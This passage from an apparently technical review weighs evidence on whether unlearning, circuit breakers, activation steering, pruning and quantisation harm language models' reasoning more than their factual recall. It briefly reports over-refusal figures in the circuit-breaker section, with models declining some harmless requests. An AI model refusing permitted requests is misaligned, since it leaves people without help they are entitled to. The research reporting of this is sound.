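A collapse on forget-set questions isn't a general loss of reasoning, and Maccoby and Wang ran no mathematics tests. They did test the model on factual questions outside the forget set, which covered the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. The combined score on these questions, which rewards similarity to the correct answer and penalises repetitive text, fell from 0.787 to between 0.549 and 0.585, a loss of 26% to 30%. With simpler methods such as gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the forget-set text less likely, the score stayed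 at 0.70 or higher, but most of those models' answers still revealed the facts they were trained to forget.

Maccoby and Wang avoid the collapse by not changing the weights. Their system checks each sentence as the model writes it, cuts the trace at the first leak, and inserts a trained vector that leads the model to say it doesn't know. The combined score stayed between 0.771 and 0.786. But the knowledge remains in the weights, so anyone who can run the model without the system can still retrieve it.

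*Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measured reasoning after unlearning more directly, in models that process images as well as text. An automatic judge checked three times whether each reasoning trace was valid and supported by the image and text provided. The model's reasoning retention is the share of traces that passed by majority vote.

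Every method that changed the weights of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B lowered this share on questions about both forgotten and retained people. R²MU lowered it severely, and the model often repeated words such as "wait" without making progress. Its recall barely changed, with accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions falling from 30.0% to 28.5% for people in the retain set and from 20.0% to 19.5% for celebrities.

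This is weaker support for the claim than it looks, because R²MU also failed to remove the knowledge it targeted. The model lost its reasoning, but its accuracy on the people it was supposed to forget fell only from 28.8% to 27.0%. Gradient ascent damaged recall much more, with accuracy on celebrities falling from 20.0% to 11.5%.

The test also doesn't measure multi-step problem solving, because a trace can be well supported by a photograph and a short biography without containing a chain of intermediate results. *LEMUR* (2026) notes that this line of work targets ordinary instruction-tuned models, not ones that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. R²MU was designed for models that already write long traces, so the severe damage may be partly due to using it on a kind of model it wasn't designed for.

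### Facts near the forget set

An MMLU average can hide the loss of facts closely related to the ones being removed. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured those related facts separately using RWKU, a benchmark in which a model must forget what it knows about particular famous people and still answer questions about closely related subjects. The paper also tested the models on MMLU and on BBH, a collection of difficult tasks that mostly require several steps of reasoning.

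The table shows some of their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. PALU makes the model uncertain at the words that carry sensitive information. RULE uses reinforcement learning to reward refusals on the forgotten topic. KARU, the team's own method, uses it to penalise the specific words that state the forgotten fact. The first two columns measure word overlap with the correct answer.

| Method | Forgotten facts | Neighbouring facts | MMLU | BBH |
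|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.9 | 87.6 | 63.3 | 40.5 |
| NPO | 31.5 | 72.1 | 62.8 | 37.9 |
| PALU | 38.0 | 76.6 | 63.0 | 35.6 |
| RULE (PPO version) | 30.3 | 61.4 | 63.3 | 38.9 |
| KARU (GRPO version) | 22.6 | 71.1 | 63.0 | 42.1 |

Across all 15 methods and variants in the study, MMLU scores stayed within 0.6 points of their original values. Scores on neighbouring facts fell in every case, by 6.2 to 26.2 points. BBH scores fell in 11 cases, stayed the same in one and rose in three.

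Whether reasoning held up better than recall therefore depends on which facts count as recall. BBH scores usually held up worse than MMLU scores, but they usually held up better than scores on neighbouring facts, at least on the raw numbers. NPO, for example, reduced the model's score by 18% on neighbouring facts and by 6% on BBH.

Guessing complicates that comparison. Many BBH tasks offer only a few possible answers, so a model with no ability could get part of the original 40.5 by guessing. If guessing alone scored about 25, NPO would lose 17% of the remaining points, nearly the same as its loss on neighbouring facts, and PALU would lose 32%, well above its 13% loss on neighbouring facts. RULE and KARU would still do more harm to neighbouring facts. KARU lowered the score on those facts by 19% while raising the BBH score.

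Refusals may also inflate the measured losses. RULE and KARU both reward the model for declining to answer questions about a person, and a model could easily start declining questions about the person's colleagues or books too. As with the TriviaQA results after refusal training, a lower score needn't mean that the model has lost the facts.

The NPO result also differs greatly from that of Wang's experiment, where a reasoning model scored zero on three tests after unlearning with the same method. The two experiments used different models, forget sets and training settings, so the cause of the difference is unclear, but NPO evidently doesn't always destroy reasoning.

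In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) studied how far the damage spreads. They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten topics, built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, and ran unlearning separately on each set. They then measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perplexity rose by a factor of 5.2 on the forget set, 3.8 on other passages about the same topic, and 2.4 on passages about other topics. The same order held for a second model and for two other methods, including NPO, although the increases there were far smaller.

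To check whether the model had lost usable knowledge, Su and colleagues wrote closed-book multiple-choice questions from the passages and gave them to the Llama model after gradient ascent. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 52.1% on the forget set, from 57.9% to 54.3% on the same topic, and from 59.0% to 56.2% on other topics. The drops on related and unrelated topics differed by less than a percentage point, so in this test the side effects outside the forget set were spread almost evenly.

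A simple model explains why damage should shrink with distance. Suppose a system predicts a number by taking the dot product of its parameters with a vector describing the example. One step of gradient ascent on a deleted example x_f shifts the parameters by some multiple k of x_f. The prediction for any other example x_q then changes by

change in prediction = k (x_f · x_q)

The added error grows with the square of this dot product. For vectors of length 1, a neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 to the deleted example has nine times the added error of one with a similarity of 0.3 (0.81 versus 0.09).

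Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, proved a version of this result by comparing the unlearned system with one retrained from scratch without the deleted examples. In their mathematical model, further training on the retain set completely repairs the damage to examples in that set, but new examples keep an error to the extent that they resemble the deleted ones. Testing only on the retain set can therefore miss the remaining damage. Their experiments used image classifiers, so the proof only suggests what might happen in a language model.

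Xu's team found one practical remedy, which is to train more often on the retain examples most at risk. Their method ranks retain examples by their distance from the forget set and gives the K nearest a higher sampling weight:

weight = 1 + β (1 − rank / K)

All other examples have a weight of 1. With β = 2 and K = 100, the nearest example appears almost three times as often as a distant one. This change raised the score on neighbouring facts from 61.6 to 67.7 with one reinforcement learning algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another.

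Wang's Qwen model lost 22% of its MATH-500 score after RMU, but only 11% of its MMLU score. Distance from the forget set can't easily explain the loss in mathematics, because competition geometry problems have little in common with texts about viruses and should be among the tasks least affected. Either traces about geometry and traces about viruses share more internal structure than their subjects suggest, or RMU also does more general damage that is especially likely to show in long answers.

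### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, adapted the idea behind RMU to harmful output in general. Training uses a set of harmful answers and a retain set, and compares the vectors of the original model with those of the model being trained:

rerouting loss = max(0, cosine of the angle between h_old and h_new), on harmful text

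retain loss = |h_new − h_old|, on the retain set

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original vector is (3, 4), the rerouting loss reaches zero when the new vector is (4, −3), or any other vector at an angle of 90 degrees or more to the original. At that point the model's internal state no longer resembles the one that led to the harmful answer, and the text usually becomes incoherent.

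During training, the weight on the rerouting loss falls from full to half, while the weight on the retain loss rises from zero to half. Zou's team trained LoRA adapters this way for only 150 steps. The retain set contained general conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous, plus some refusals for Llama-3.

The average success rate across a range of attacks fell from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The next table shows how the models' scores changed on six standard tests. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and HellaSwag and Winogrande test common sense.

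| Test | Mistral before | Mistral after | Llama-3 before | Llama-3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42.9 | 44.1 | 78.6 | 78.5 |
| MMLU | 59.1 | 58.9 | 65.6 | 65.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.0 | 61.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 66.8 | 67.0 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| HellaSwag | 84.8 | 82.6 | 78.6 | 76.8 |
| Winogrande | 76.8 | 77.4 | 75.9 | 76.7 |

Scores on GSM8K, the only test that requires a written multi-step solution, rose slightly in Mistral and fell by 0.1 points in Llama-3. MMLU scores fell by 0.2 points in Mistral and 0.6 in Llama-3. The only sizable loss in both models was about 2 points on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. These results give no sign that circuit breakers harm reasoning more than knowledge, or that they do much harm to either.

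However, these tests are easier than those in Wang's study. GSM8K solutions are short, and neither Mistral nor Llama-3 writes the thousands of tokens that a reasoning model may need for an AIME problem. The tests would therefore not have detected damage that only appears in long traces.

Circuit breakers may also do less damage than RMU because the rerouting loss stops changing the new vector once it is at a right angle to the old one, whereas RMU keeps moving the vector until it reaches one particular random point. When Zou and colleagues tried an RMU-style loss in their setup, training did not converge. The retain set also matters, since leaving the refusal examples out of it made the Llama-3 model harder to attack but lowered its general capabilities.

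In the same study, R2D2, a version of Mistral trained to resist attacks, scored lower than Mistral-7B-Instruct on GSM8K (38.1 against 42.9) but higher on MMLU (61.3 against 59.1). This seems to fit the claim that safety modifications damage reasoning more than knowledge. But R2D2's developers trained it from the Mistral base model, not from Mistral-7B-Instruct, so the differences may come from the rest of its training.

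The clearest damage from circuit breakers was over-refusal. Zou's team gave the models 500 harmless requests from real conversations with ChatGPT. Mistral's refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4%, and Llama-3's rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. R2D2 refused 10.6% of the same requests, and Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6%.

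## Does steering a model's activations hurt reasoning or recall more?

Steering can lower scores on both mathematics and knowledge tests. The loss depends mainly on how strong the steering is and how many tokens it affects. There is little evidence that reasoning suffers more than recall. In the most direct comparison, refusal steering reduced a small model's MMLU score by a larger percentage than its GSM8K score.

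### How steering works

A steering vector is usually the difference between two averages. To make one for refusal, developers run the model on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers. They record the activation at a chosen layer for the last token of each prompt, and calculate

v = average activation on refused prompts − average activation on answered prompts

If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 6) for refused prompts and (2, 2) for answered ones, v would be (1, 4). While the model runs, the program then replaces the activation h at that layer with

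h' = h + αv

where α sets the strength. With α = 0.5, an activation of (5, 1) becomes (5.5, 3), and the higher layers work from the new numbers.

The model computes new activations for every token, so the program has to add the steering vector each time, or 500 times for a 500-token solution. Each new token's activations also depend, through attention, on the shifted activations of the tokens before it.

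Constant steering adds the same vector regardless of the text, so it pushes a line of algebra towards refusal as strongly as it pushes a request for bomb-making instructions. A LoRA adapter is more selective because the change it makes to a layer's output, BAh, depends on the activation h. Training on harmless examples can keep that change small where it isn't needed. Conditional steering is meant to achieve similar selectivity by adding the vector only when the activation passes a test, such as close resemblance to the activations from known malicious prompts.

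One might expect constant steering to hurt mathematics most, because a worked solution takes hundreds of steered tokens, while a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter.

### Mathematics and knowledge in the same steered model

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested both abilities in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, here 32 features out of 24,576. The team asked the model for a manual on making Molotov cocktails, listed the features that were active during its refusal, and chose the one that raised refusals most consistently. They then held that feature at a fixed value c for every token:

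h' = h + (c − a)d

Here a is the feature's normal activation and d is its direction. Where the feature would normally be inactive, a is zero, and the method is the same as constant steering with the vector d.

The table also includes two other methods. One is a system prompt telling the model to consider safety. The other uses the same prompt and steers 64 of the model's attention heads to focus on that prompt. The refusal rates come from Wild Guard, a benchmark of safe and unsafe requests. The MMLU losses include a correction for guessing.

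| Method | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | Share lost | GSM8K | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.33 | 6.03 | 68.80 | – | 82.50 | – |
| Safety prompt | 69.50 | 18.10 | 68.00 | 2% | 83.50 | −1% |
| Prompt and attention steering | 91.60 | 56.40 | 56.30 | 29% | 69.10 | 16% |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.65 | 40.63 | 58.62 | 23% | 69.98 | 15% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.02 | 68.36 | 35.98 | 75% | 35.56 | 57% |

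All three forms of steering reduce the model's MMLU score by a larger percentage than its GSM8K score, the opposite of the claimed pattern. Without the correction for guessing, the model would appear to lose 48% of its MMLU score at the highest setting, less than it loses on GSM8K.

The model didn't refuse any benchmark questions, so refusals can't explain these losses, though they could explain the loss on TriviaQA after refusal training. Some answers may still have been in a format the scoring program couldn't read. The comparison also doesn't isolate recall, because MMLU mixes recall with reasoning. The score on the third benchmark, TruthfulQA, fell from 65.0 to 60.1 and then 53.8, but that benchmark isn't a pure test of recall either.

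The damage grew quickly as the steering got stronger. Holding the feature at 10 lowered the GSM8K score by 12.5 points, and raising it from 10 to 12 lowered the score by another 34.4. That increase to 12 raised refusals of unsafe requests by only 5.4 points, although it also cut the success rate of attacks spread over several messages from 42.7% to 32.6%.

### A comparison with TriviaQA

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) used both MMLU and TriviaQA, which is a purer test of recall. They steered six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards and away from several behaviours, and ran the two benchmarks for three of those behaviours: preferring immediate rewards, opposing LGBTQ rights, and awareness of being a language model. MMLU scores changed by up to 12.3 points and TriviaQA scores by at most 3.7.

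The 12.3-point change doesn't support the claim because it was a gain, with Qwen2.5-7B rising from 46.1 to 58.4 on MMLU. Its unsteered score was 20 points below that of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, so that test probably understated what the model knew. Each of the four Qwen models kept the same TriviaQA score to the first decimal place under every vector, even when its MMLU score moved by several points, so the steering may not have been active during the TriviaQA runs. Gemma-7B scored 22.0 on MMLU with and without steering, which is below chance.

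Only Llama-2-7B gives a usable comparison, and its results better fit the claim that steering hurts reasoning more than recall. It lost a larger share of its MMLU score than of its TriviaQA score in all six settings. In the most extreme case, MMLU fell from 59.6 to 51.1, a loss of about a quarter after correcting for guessing, while TriviaQA fell from 47.0 to 46.1.

The way the team made the vectors may have contributed to this. They computed each one from pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differed only in the answer letter, and recorded the activation at that letter. If a vector kept a bias toward one letter, it would disrupt MMLU but not TriviaQA. Neither benchmark requires a long solution, so the result can't show that multi-step reasoning is especially fragile. The vectors also weren't meant to make the models safer, and some raised the success rate of attacks by up to 57 points.

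### Steering that hurts facts more than logic

A vector can also do the reverse. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) wanted models to judge whether an argument is valid regardless of whether its conclusion is true. For example, if everything with fins lives in the desert, and dolphins have fins, it follows that dolphins live in the desert. Models often call such arguments invalid because the conclusion is absurd.

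The team rewrote each argument with letters in place of the content words, as in "All X need Y". They trained small networks to predict, from the activation for the original argument, the activation the model would have for an abstract one. During a run they blended the two:

new activation = (1 − α) × original + α × predicted

The blend is weakest at the start of the argument and reaches full strength at the end. Across six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the average score on English arguments rose from 58.1 to 97.0. This score penalises reliance on plausibility.

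Maraia and colleagues then tested the steered models on subjects from a multilingual version of MMLU. As α increased, scores in factual subjects such as geography, biology and world history fell sharply, while scores in formal logic often held up better. They had predicted this because the method is designed to suppress content. The method isn't safety steering, though, and multiple-choice logic questions are much shorter than competition mathematics. Models also tend to start with lower scores in formal logic and abstract algebra than in geography, so those scores have less room to fall. Still, the experiment is evidence against a general rule that disturbing activations harms reasoning first. Which ability suffers depends partly on what the steering suppresses.

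### Can developers predict the side effects?

One way to predict the side effects of steering is to compare the vectors for different behaviours. If the vector for refusal pointed in nearly the same direction as the one for careful working, steering refusal should also affect careful working. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested how well such comparisons predict side effects in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They studied 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, brevity and refusal, in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered each behaviour at five strengths and had another language model score the answers for all 67.

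Between a third and a half of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. Similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects.

One reason is that side effects are often asymmetric. The angle between two steering vectors is the same in either order, so a method based on angles has to make the same prediction whichever one is used to steer. But in Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like these.

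Angles were more predictive in a study by Li and colleagues, which asked a narrower question. In five of their six models, the angle between a steering vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how much the vector changed the success of one type of attack. They fitted this relationship to about nine vectors per model. Ong and colleagues scored refusal behaviour, using about 50 vectors per model, and found no positive correlation with the angle.

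Their own forecasting method uses the model's behaviour without steering. From ordinary text, it learns a matrix W that estimates how a change at the steered layer will look a few layers later, and a probe r for each behaviour, a direction that tracks how strongly the behaviour is present. The forecast for steering with v is

predicted side effect = (Wv) · r

The method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases among the 10% of side effects it expected to be largest. Always guessing the more common direction was right in 50% to 58%.

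In the study, steering tended to make answers either more elaborate or more terse, and this one pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. The study didn't test mathematics or recall, but a vector that makes a model terse could remove the working from a GSM8K solution and barely affect a one-letter MMLU answer. The model would then appear to reason worse even if it could still solve the problem when it wrote out the steps.

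### Steering only some of the tokens

If constant steering causes damage by steering tokens that need no correction, skipping those tokens should help. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared constant steering with two conditional methods. They gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to conceal its mistakes or be dismissive of people in distress, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion.

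Both conditional methods measure how far each token's activation extends along the steering direction, a number called its projection, ρ. If ρ is above a threshold m, they leave the token alone. Below the threshold, the target method moves the projection to a fixed value s, and the mirror method moves it by an amount that depends on its distance from the threshold:

target method: shift = s − ρ

mirror method: shift = 2α(m − ρ)

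Suppose m is 10, s is 40 and α is 4. A token with a projection of 9 is barely below the threshold, but the target method shifts it by 31, while the mirror method shifts it by only 8. The target method shifts a token with a projection of 2 by 38, and the mirror method shifts it by 64.

The honesty and compassion scores below run from 0 to 100 and come from conversations under the harmful system prompts.

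| Method | Honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Constant | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Target | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

Under honesty steering, the target method lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16.4 points, more than constant steering did. Herbster and colleagues traced this drop to the honesty threshold. Llama's activations for neutral text lie near or below it, so the method kept shifting tokens in harmless exam questions all the way to the target. In Qwen3.6-27B, the same method kept the MMLU score within about 0.6 points of the original while raising honesty from 31 to 66. A condition that limits steering to the relevant tokens in one model can therefore fail to do so in another.

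The mirror method preserved Llama's MMLU score best, but it restored the least honesty and compassion. Some of its advantage may come from milder steering.

The team also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that test how well a model follows instructions and reasons over several turns, with another model grading the answers from 1 to 10. With the mirror method, scores stayed close to the original for both traits. With the target method, they stayed close for compassion but fell for honesty, and with constant steering they fell markedly at higher strengths. The team considered MMLU the most sensitive of their benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that steering damages reasoning more than knowledge. But MT-Bench's ten-point grades aren't comparable to MMLU's percentage of correct answers, and the study included neither a mathematics test nor a closed-book recall test.

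Strong constant steering badly damaged performance on every benchmark. With compassion steering, it eventually pushed MMLU accuracy below chance. In a toxicity experiment, a grader compared the steered and unsteered models' answers to general requests. The steered model won 37% of comparisons at the lowest strength and 1% at the highest. A 50% win rate would mean no loss. Over ten turns of conversation with compassion steering, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% with the constant method but stayed stable with the mirror method.

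*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) removes the threshold. It adds Δh to the activation h, where Δ is a matrix chosen so that Δh is zero for a sample of harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector for malicious ones. Suppose every harmless activation has the form (x, 0), and a malicious one is (3, 2). If Δ maps (a, b) to (−b, 2b), the method adds nothing to the harmless activations and adds (−2, 4) to the malicious one.

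Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer largely preserves general abilities, while earlier steering methods reduce them. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that, in three models, AlphaSteer gave a worse trade-off between steering and MMLU accuracy than a method that scales the steering separately for each token. AlphaSteer's losses were especially large in Qwen2.5-7B.

AlphaSteer's mathematical guarantee may not hold throughout a long solution. It covers only the activations in the harmless sample, which come from the last token of each prompt. An activation from the middle of a long calculation may be quite different from these, in which case Δh need not be zero. RMU had a similar weakness when its retain set contained encyclopaedia articles but no reasoning traces.

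### Intervening early in a reasoning trace

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, limited when their system, SafeThink, intervenes. A separate safety model scores each step of a reasoning trace. When a step scores below a threshold, SafeThink discards it, inserts the words "Wait, think safely", and lets the model continue. This changes the text instead of the activations, so it isn't steering in the sense used above, but it involves the same choice between constant and conditional intervention.

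The team tested it on multimodal reasoning models, which accept images as well as text. MathVista contains math problems with pictures. The figures are averages over several models.

| Method | Successful attacks | MathVista accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.01 | 63.51 |
| SafeThink | 5.30 | 63.46 |
| Fixed safety phrase before every trace | 31.75 | 60.86 |
| Shortened reasoning (LessThink) | 31.78 | 52.98 |
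| No reasoning (ZeroThink) | 31.09 | 54.41 |

SafeThink barely changed mathematics scores, while adding a safety phrase to every trace lowered them by 2.65 points. This is probably because the safety model rarely flags a geometry problem as unsafe, so SafeThink seldom intervened on MathVista. The team ran no recall test, so we don't know whether any of these methods affects factual knowledge.

The evidence on early intervention comes from a different experiment. Ghosal and colleagues allowed SafeThink to act only during the first few steps of each trace, and found that one to three steps were usually enough to prevent most successful attacks. They measured attack success in this experiment, not mathematics. To explain why brief intervention should also preserve ability, they give a bound on how far the steered model's output can drift from its usual output:

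total deviation ≤ deviation at step 1 + ... + deviation at step m

where m is the last step at which the system may intervene. After that, the model continues by its usual rules and adds nothing to the sum. With constant steering, every step adds a term, so a longer solution has more room to drift. The bound limits how much the distribution of traces changes, but not how much accuracy falls, since one wrong number in the first step can still spoil everything after it.

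## Do changes unrelated to safety show the same pattern?

Changes with no safety purpose don't consistently harm reasoning more than recall. Removing whole layers from a model damages mathematics far more than factual recall, but deleting individual weights tends to damage recall first. Storing the weights less precisely gives mixed results. Some of the decline in mathematics comes from arithmetic errors in otherwise sound solutions.

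Developers delete weights or layers (pruning) and store weights with fewer bits (quantisation) to make models cheaper to run. Neither involves harmful requests, refusals or a forget set. If these changes also lowered mathematics scores more than TriviaQA scores, reasoning would probably be fragile under any disturbance, and we wouldn't need an explanation specific to safety training. If recall fails first, reasoning isn't fragile in general, and a safety modification that mainly hurts reasoning must damage it in a more specific way.

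### Deleting weights by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model used to recite memorised text. Their edit to these parts could be used for unlearning, but it is close to a neutral change because it uses no forget set and targets no topic.

The method depends on the curvature of the loss, which is the model's error in predicting text. Curvature measures how sharply the error grows when the weights move in a particular direction. The team edited feed-forward weights in three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, in four steps:

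1. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix W, they recorded the activations going in and the gradients at the output, which show how the error responds to small changes there.
2. They found the main directions of the gradients, u_i, and of the activations, v_j, along with the strength of each, λ_i and μ_j.
3. They rewrote W as a sum of simple components, one for each pair of directions, and estimated each component's curvature:

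   W = sum of C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, with curvature of component (i, j) ≈ λ_i μ_j

4. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

With four components of curvature 50, 30, 15 and 5, for example, the method would keep the first two and delete the others.

Low curvature suggests memorisation because the estimate is an average over many texts. A component with a curvature of 50 on one memorised passage and zero on 999 other texts averages only 0.05, while a component with a curvature of 1 on all 1,000 texts averages 1.

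The table shows how much of its original score the model kept on each kind of task, with one example test per row. The last column gives the results for BalancedSubnet, an existing unlearning method that switches off individual weights to make the model worse at a set of memorised passages.

| Kind of task | Share kept after curvature edit | Example test | Before | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
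|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% | TriviaQA with source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% | TriviaQA | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Memorised text | 3–16% | Training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |

The curvature edit fits the claimed pattern if we compare only GSM8K, where the model lost 34%, and TriviaQA, where it lost 17%. The gap is smaller if we use PopQA, another closed-book test, where the model lost 26%. The damage to recall fell mostly on rare facts. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies dropped by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries barely changed.

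BalancedSubnet, a real unlearning method, also fits the pattern, losing 10% on GSM8K and 2% on TriviaQA. However, its output often broke down into repetitions of the word "measure", mostly on memorised passages but sometimes on ordinary text. A worked solution is longer than a trivia answer, so there are more chances for this to happen.

Both edits hurt the model's prediction of general text about equally, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8 and 23.6. But the curvature edit lowered the GSM8K score by more than three times as many points as the other edit. The loss in mathematics therefore depends on which weights an edit changes, not only on how much it damages the model overall.

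### Inference and calculation

One GSM8K problem shows what the curvature edit did. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. How many sheep do the three cities have together? Before the edit, the model worked out 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, then added 20 + 80 + 160 = 260. After the edit, its solution was the same word for word until the last sum, where it wrote 20 + 80 + 160 = 220.

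The edited model still chose the right numbers to add and got both multiplications right. Its inference (its choice of steps) was intact, but its calculation had become unreliable. Some edited solutions differed more from the original, but scores on individual BBH tasks fit this pattern. Accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on multi-step arithmetic and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects. It rose from 56.4% to 60.8% on puzzles that ask for the order of three objects given a few clues, and stayed at 40.4% on those with five objects.

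Some of the other evidence that logic survived is weaker. On a task about tracking three shuffled objects, the original model scored 34.8%, barely above chance, so it had almost no ability to lose. The gain on Boolean expressions was 12 questions out of 250. Merullo and colleagues illustrate it with the expression "False or not (True) and False", which the edited model correctly evaluated as False. But the model reached that answer by grouping the terms in the wrong order and wrongly taking "False or not (True)" to be True.

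Merullo's team can't say why arithmetic is so vulnerable. The model may have memorised many small sums as facts, or exact calculation may need specialised mechanisms that few other tasks use.

A lower GSM8K score doesn't show whether a model has become worse at inference or at calculation. The same is true of the MATH-500 losses that Huang's team found after refusal training and Wang's team found after unlearning. The difference matters because a calculator could make up for much of a loss in calculation but not for a loss in inference.

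### Pruning individual weights

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, found that recall fails early when a model loses individual weights. They pruned models with 13 to 33 billion parameters, now several generations old, and measured how many weights they could delete before accuracy fell by 5% of its original value. When the models had to answer from memory, the limit was 30% for TriviaQA and 40% for WebQuestions. When the prompt included a text with the answer, the limit rose to 50% for TriviaQA and 60% for a set of questions from Google searches. It reached 70% when the text gave a made-up answer that contradicted what the model had learned.

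Jin's result matches the gap between closed-book and open-book questions in Merullo's experiment. But finding an answer in a text doesn't require a chain of intermediate results, so Jin's experiment shows only that recall is more fragile than reading.

Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) tested harder reasoning in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*. They compressed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and gave it AIME problems and closed-book MuSiQue questions, which require the model to recall and connect several facts. The MuSiQue scores measure word overlap with the correct answer.

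| Change | AIME 2024 | Share lost | MuSiQue | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of weights pruned | 63.3 → 63.3 | 0% | 21.8 → 21.4 | 2% |
| 40% pruned | 63.3 → 56.7 | 10% | 21.8 → 13.8 | 37% |
| 50% pruned | 63.3 → 26.7 | 58% | 21.8 → 12.8 | 42% |
| 60% pruned | 63.3 → 0.0 | 100% | 21.8 → 6.4 | 71% |
| 4-bit quantisation (GPTQ) | 65.6 → 66.7 | −2% | 21.6 → 18.2 | 16% |
| 3-bit quantisation (GPTQ) | 65.6 → 46.7 | 29% | 21.6 → 11.9 | 45% |

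With 40% of its weights pruned, the model lost over a third of its MuSiQue score but solved only two fewer AIME problems. At 50%, its AIME score collapsed, and the AIME loss became the larger of the two. The amount of pruning therefore affects which ability looks more fragile.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that knowledge depends on the number of weights more than reasoning does, and they recommend quantisation for tasks that need knowledge because it keeps every weight. Their figures only partly support this, since quantisation to 3 bits kept every weight but still lowered the model's MuSiQue score by 45%, more than pruning 40% of the weights did.

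The tests are also small, with 30 AIME problems and 100 MuSiQue questions, and MuSiQue doesn't test recall alone. The smaller DeepSeek models scored so low on MuSiQue before compression that their scores could hardly fall further. One 4-billion-parameter model from another family seems to show the opposite pattern, though on weak evidence. Quantising it to 4 bits lowered its AIME score from 36.7 to 26.7, a difference of three problems, and left its share of exact MuSiQue answers at 4%, which was already close to zero.

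### Removing whole layers

Removing layers gives the clearest support for the idea that reasoning is fragile. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) set the weights of one layer at a time to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, so that the residual stream passed through that layer almost unchanged. Removing the most important layers cut scores on GSM8K and MATH-500 by 60% to 80%, while the largest drops on TriviaQA were 10% to 30%.

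The critical layers were 15 and 18 in Llama and 23 in Qwen. They were the same in the base models and after instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or training on another model's reasoning traces. Without layer 23, Qwen still wrote fluent text. A modification that happens to disturb that layer could therefore remove much of a Qwen model's mathematical ability, while a similar disturbance elsewhere might have little effect on it.

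A later paper by members of the same group, *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), examines what the models get wrong. In one problem, a man's 4 chickens become 8 times as many, and each lays 6 eggs a day. A pruned model correctly found 32 chickens and multiplied by 6, but wrote 364 instead of 192. It then multiplied 364 by 7 for the weekly total and wrote 2,448 instead of 2,548. As with the sheep, its steps were right but its arithmetic was wrong.

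To test calculation separately, the team asked questions with single-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" Removing a quarter of the layers lowered average accuracy from 72.5% to 29%. Further training on answers from the unpruned model raised it only to 51.1%. The model had to produce just one token, so neither a long solution nor an unreadable answer can explain the loss.

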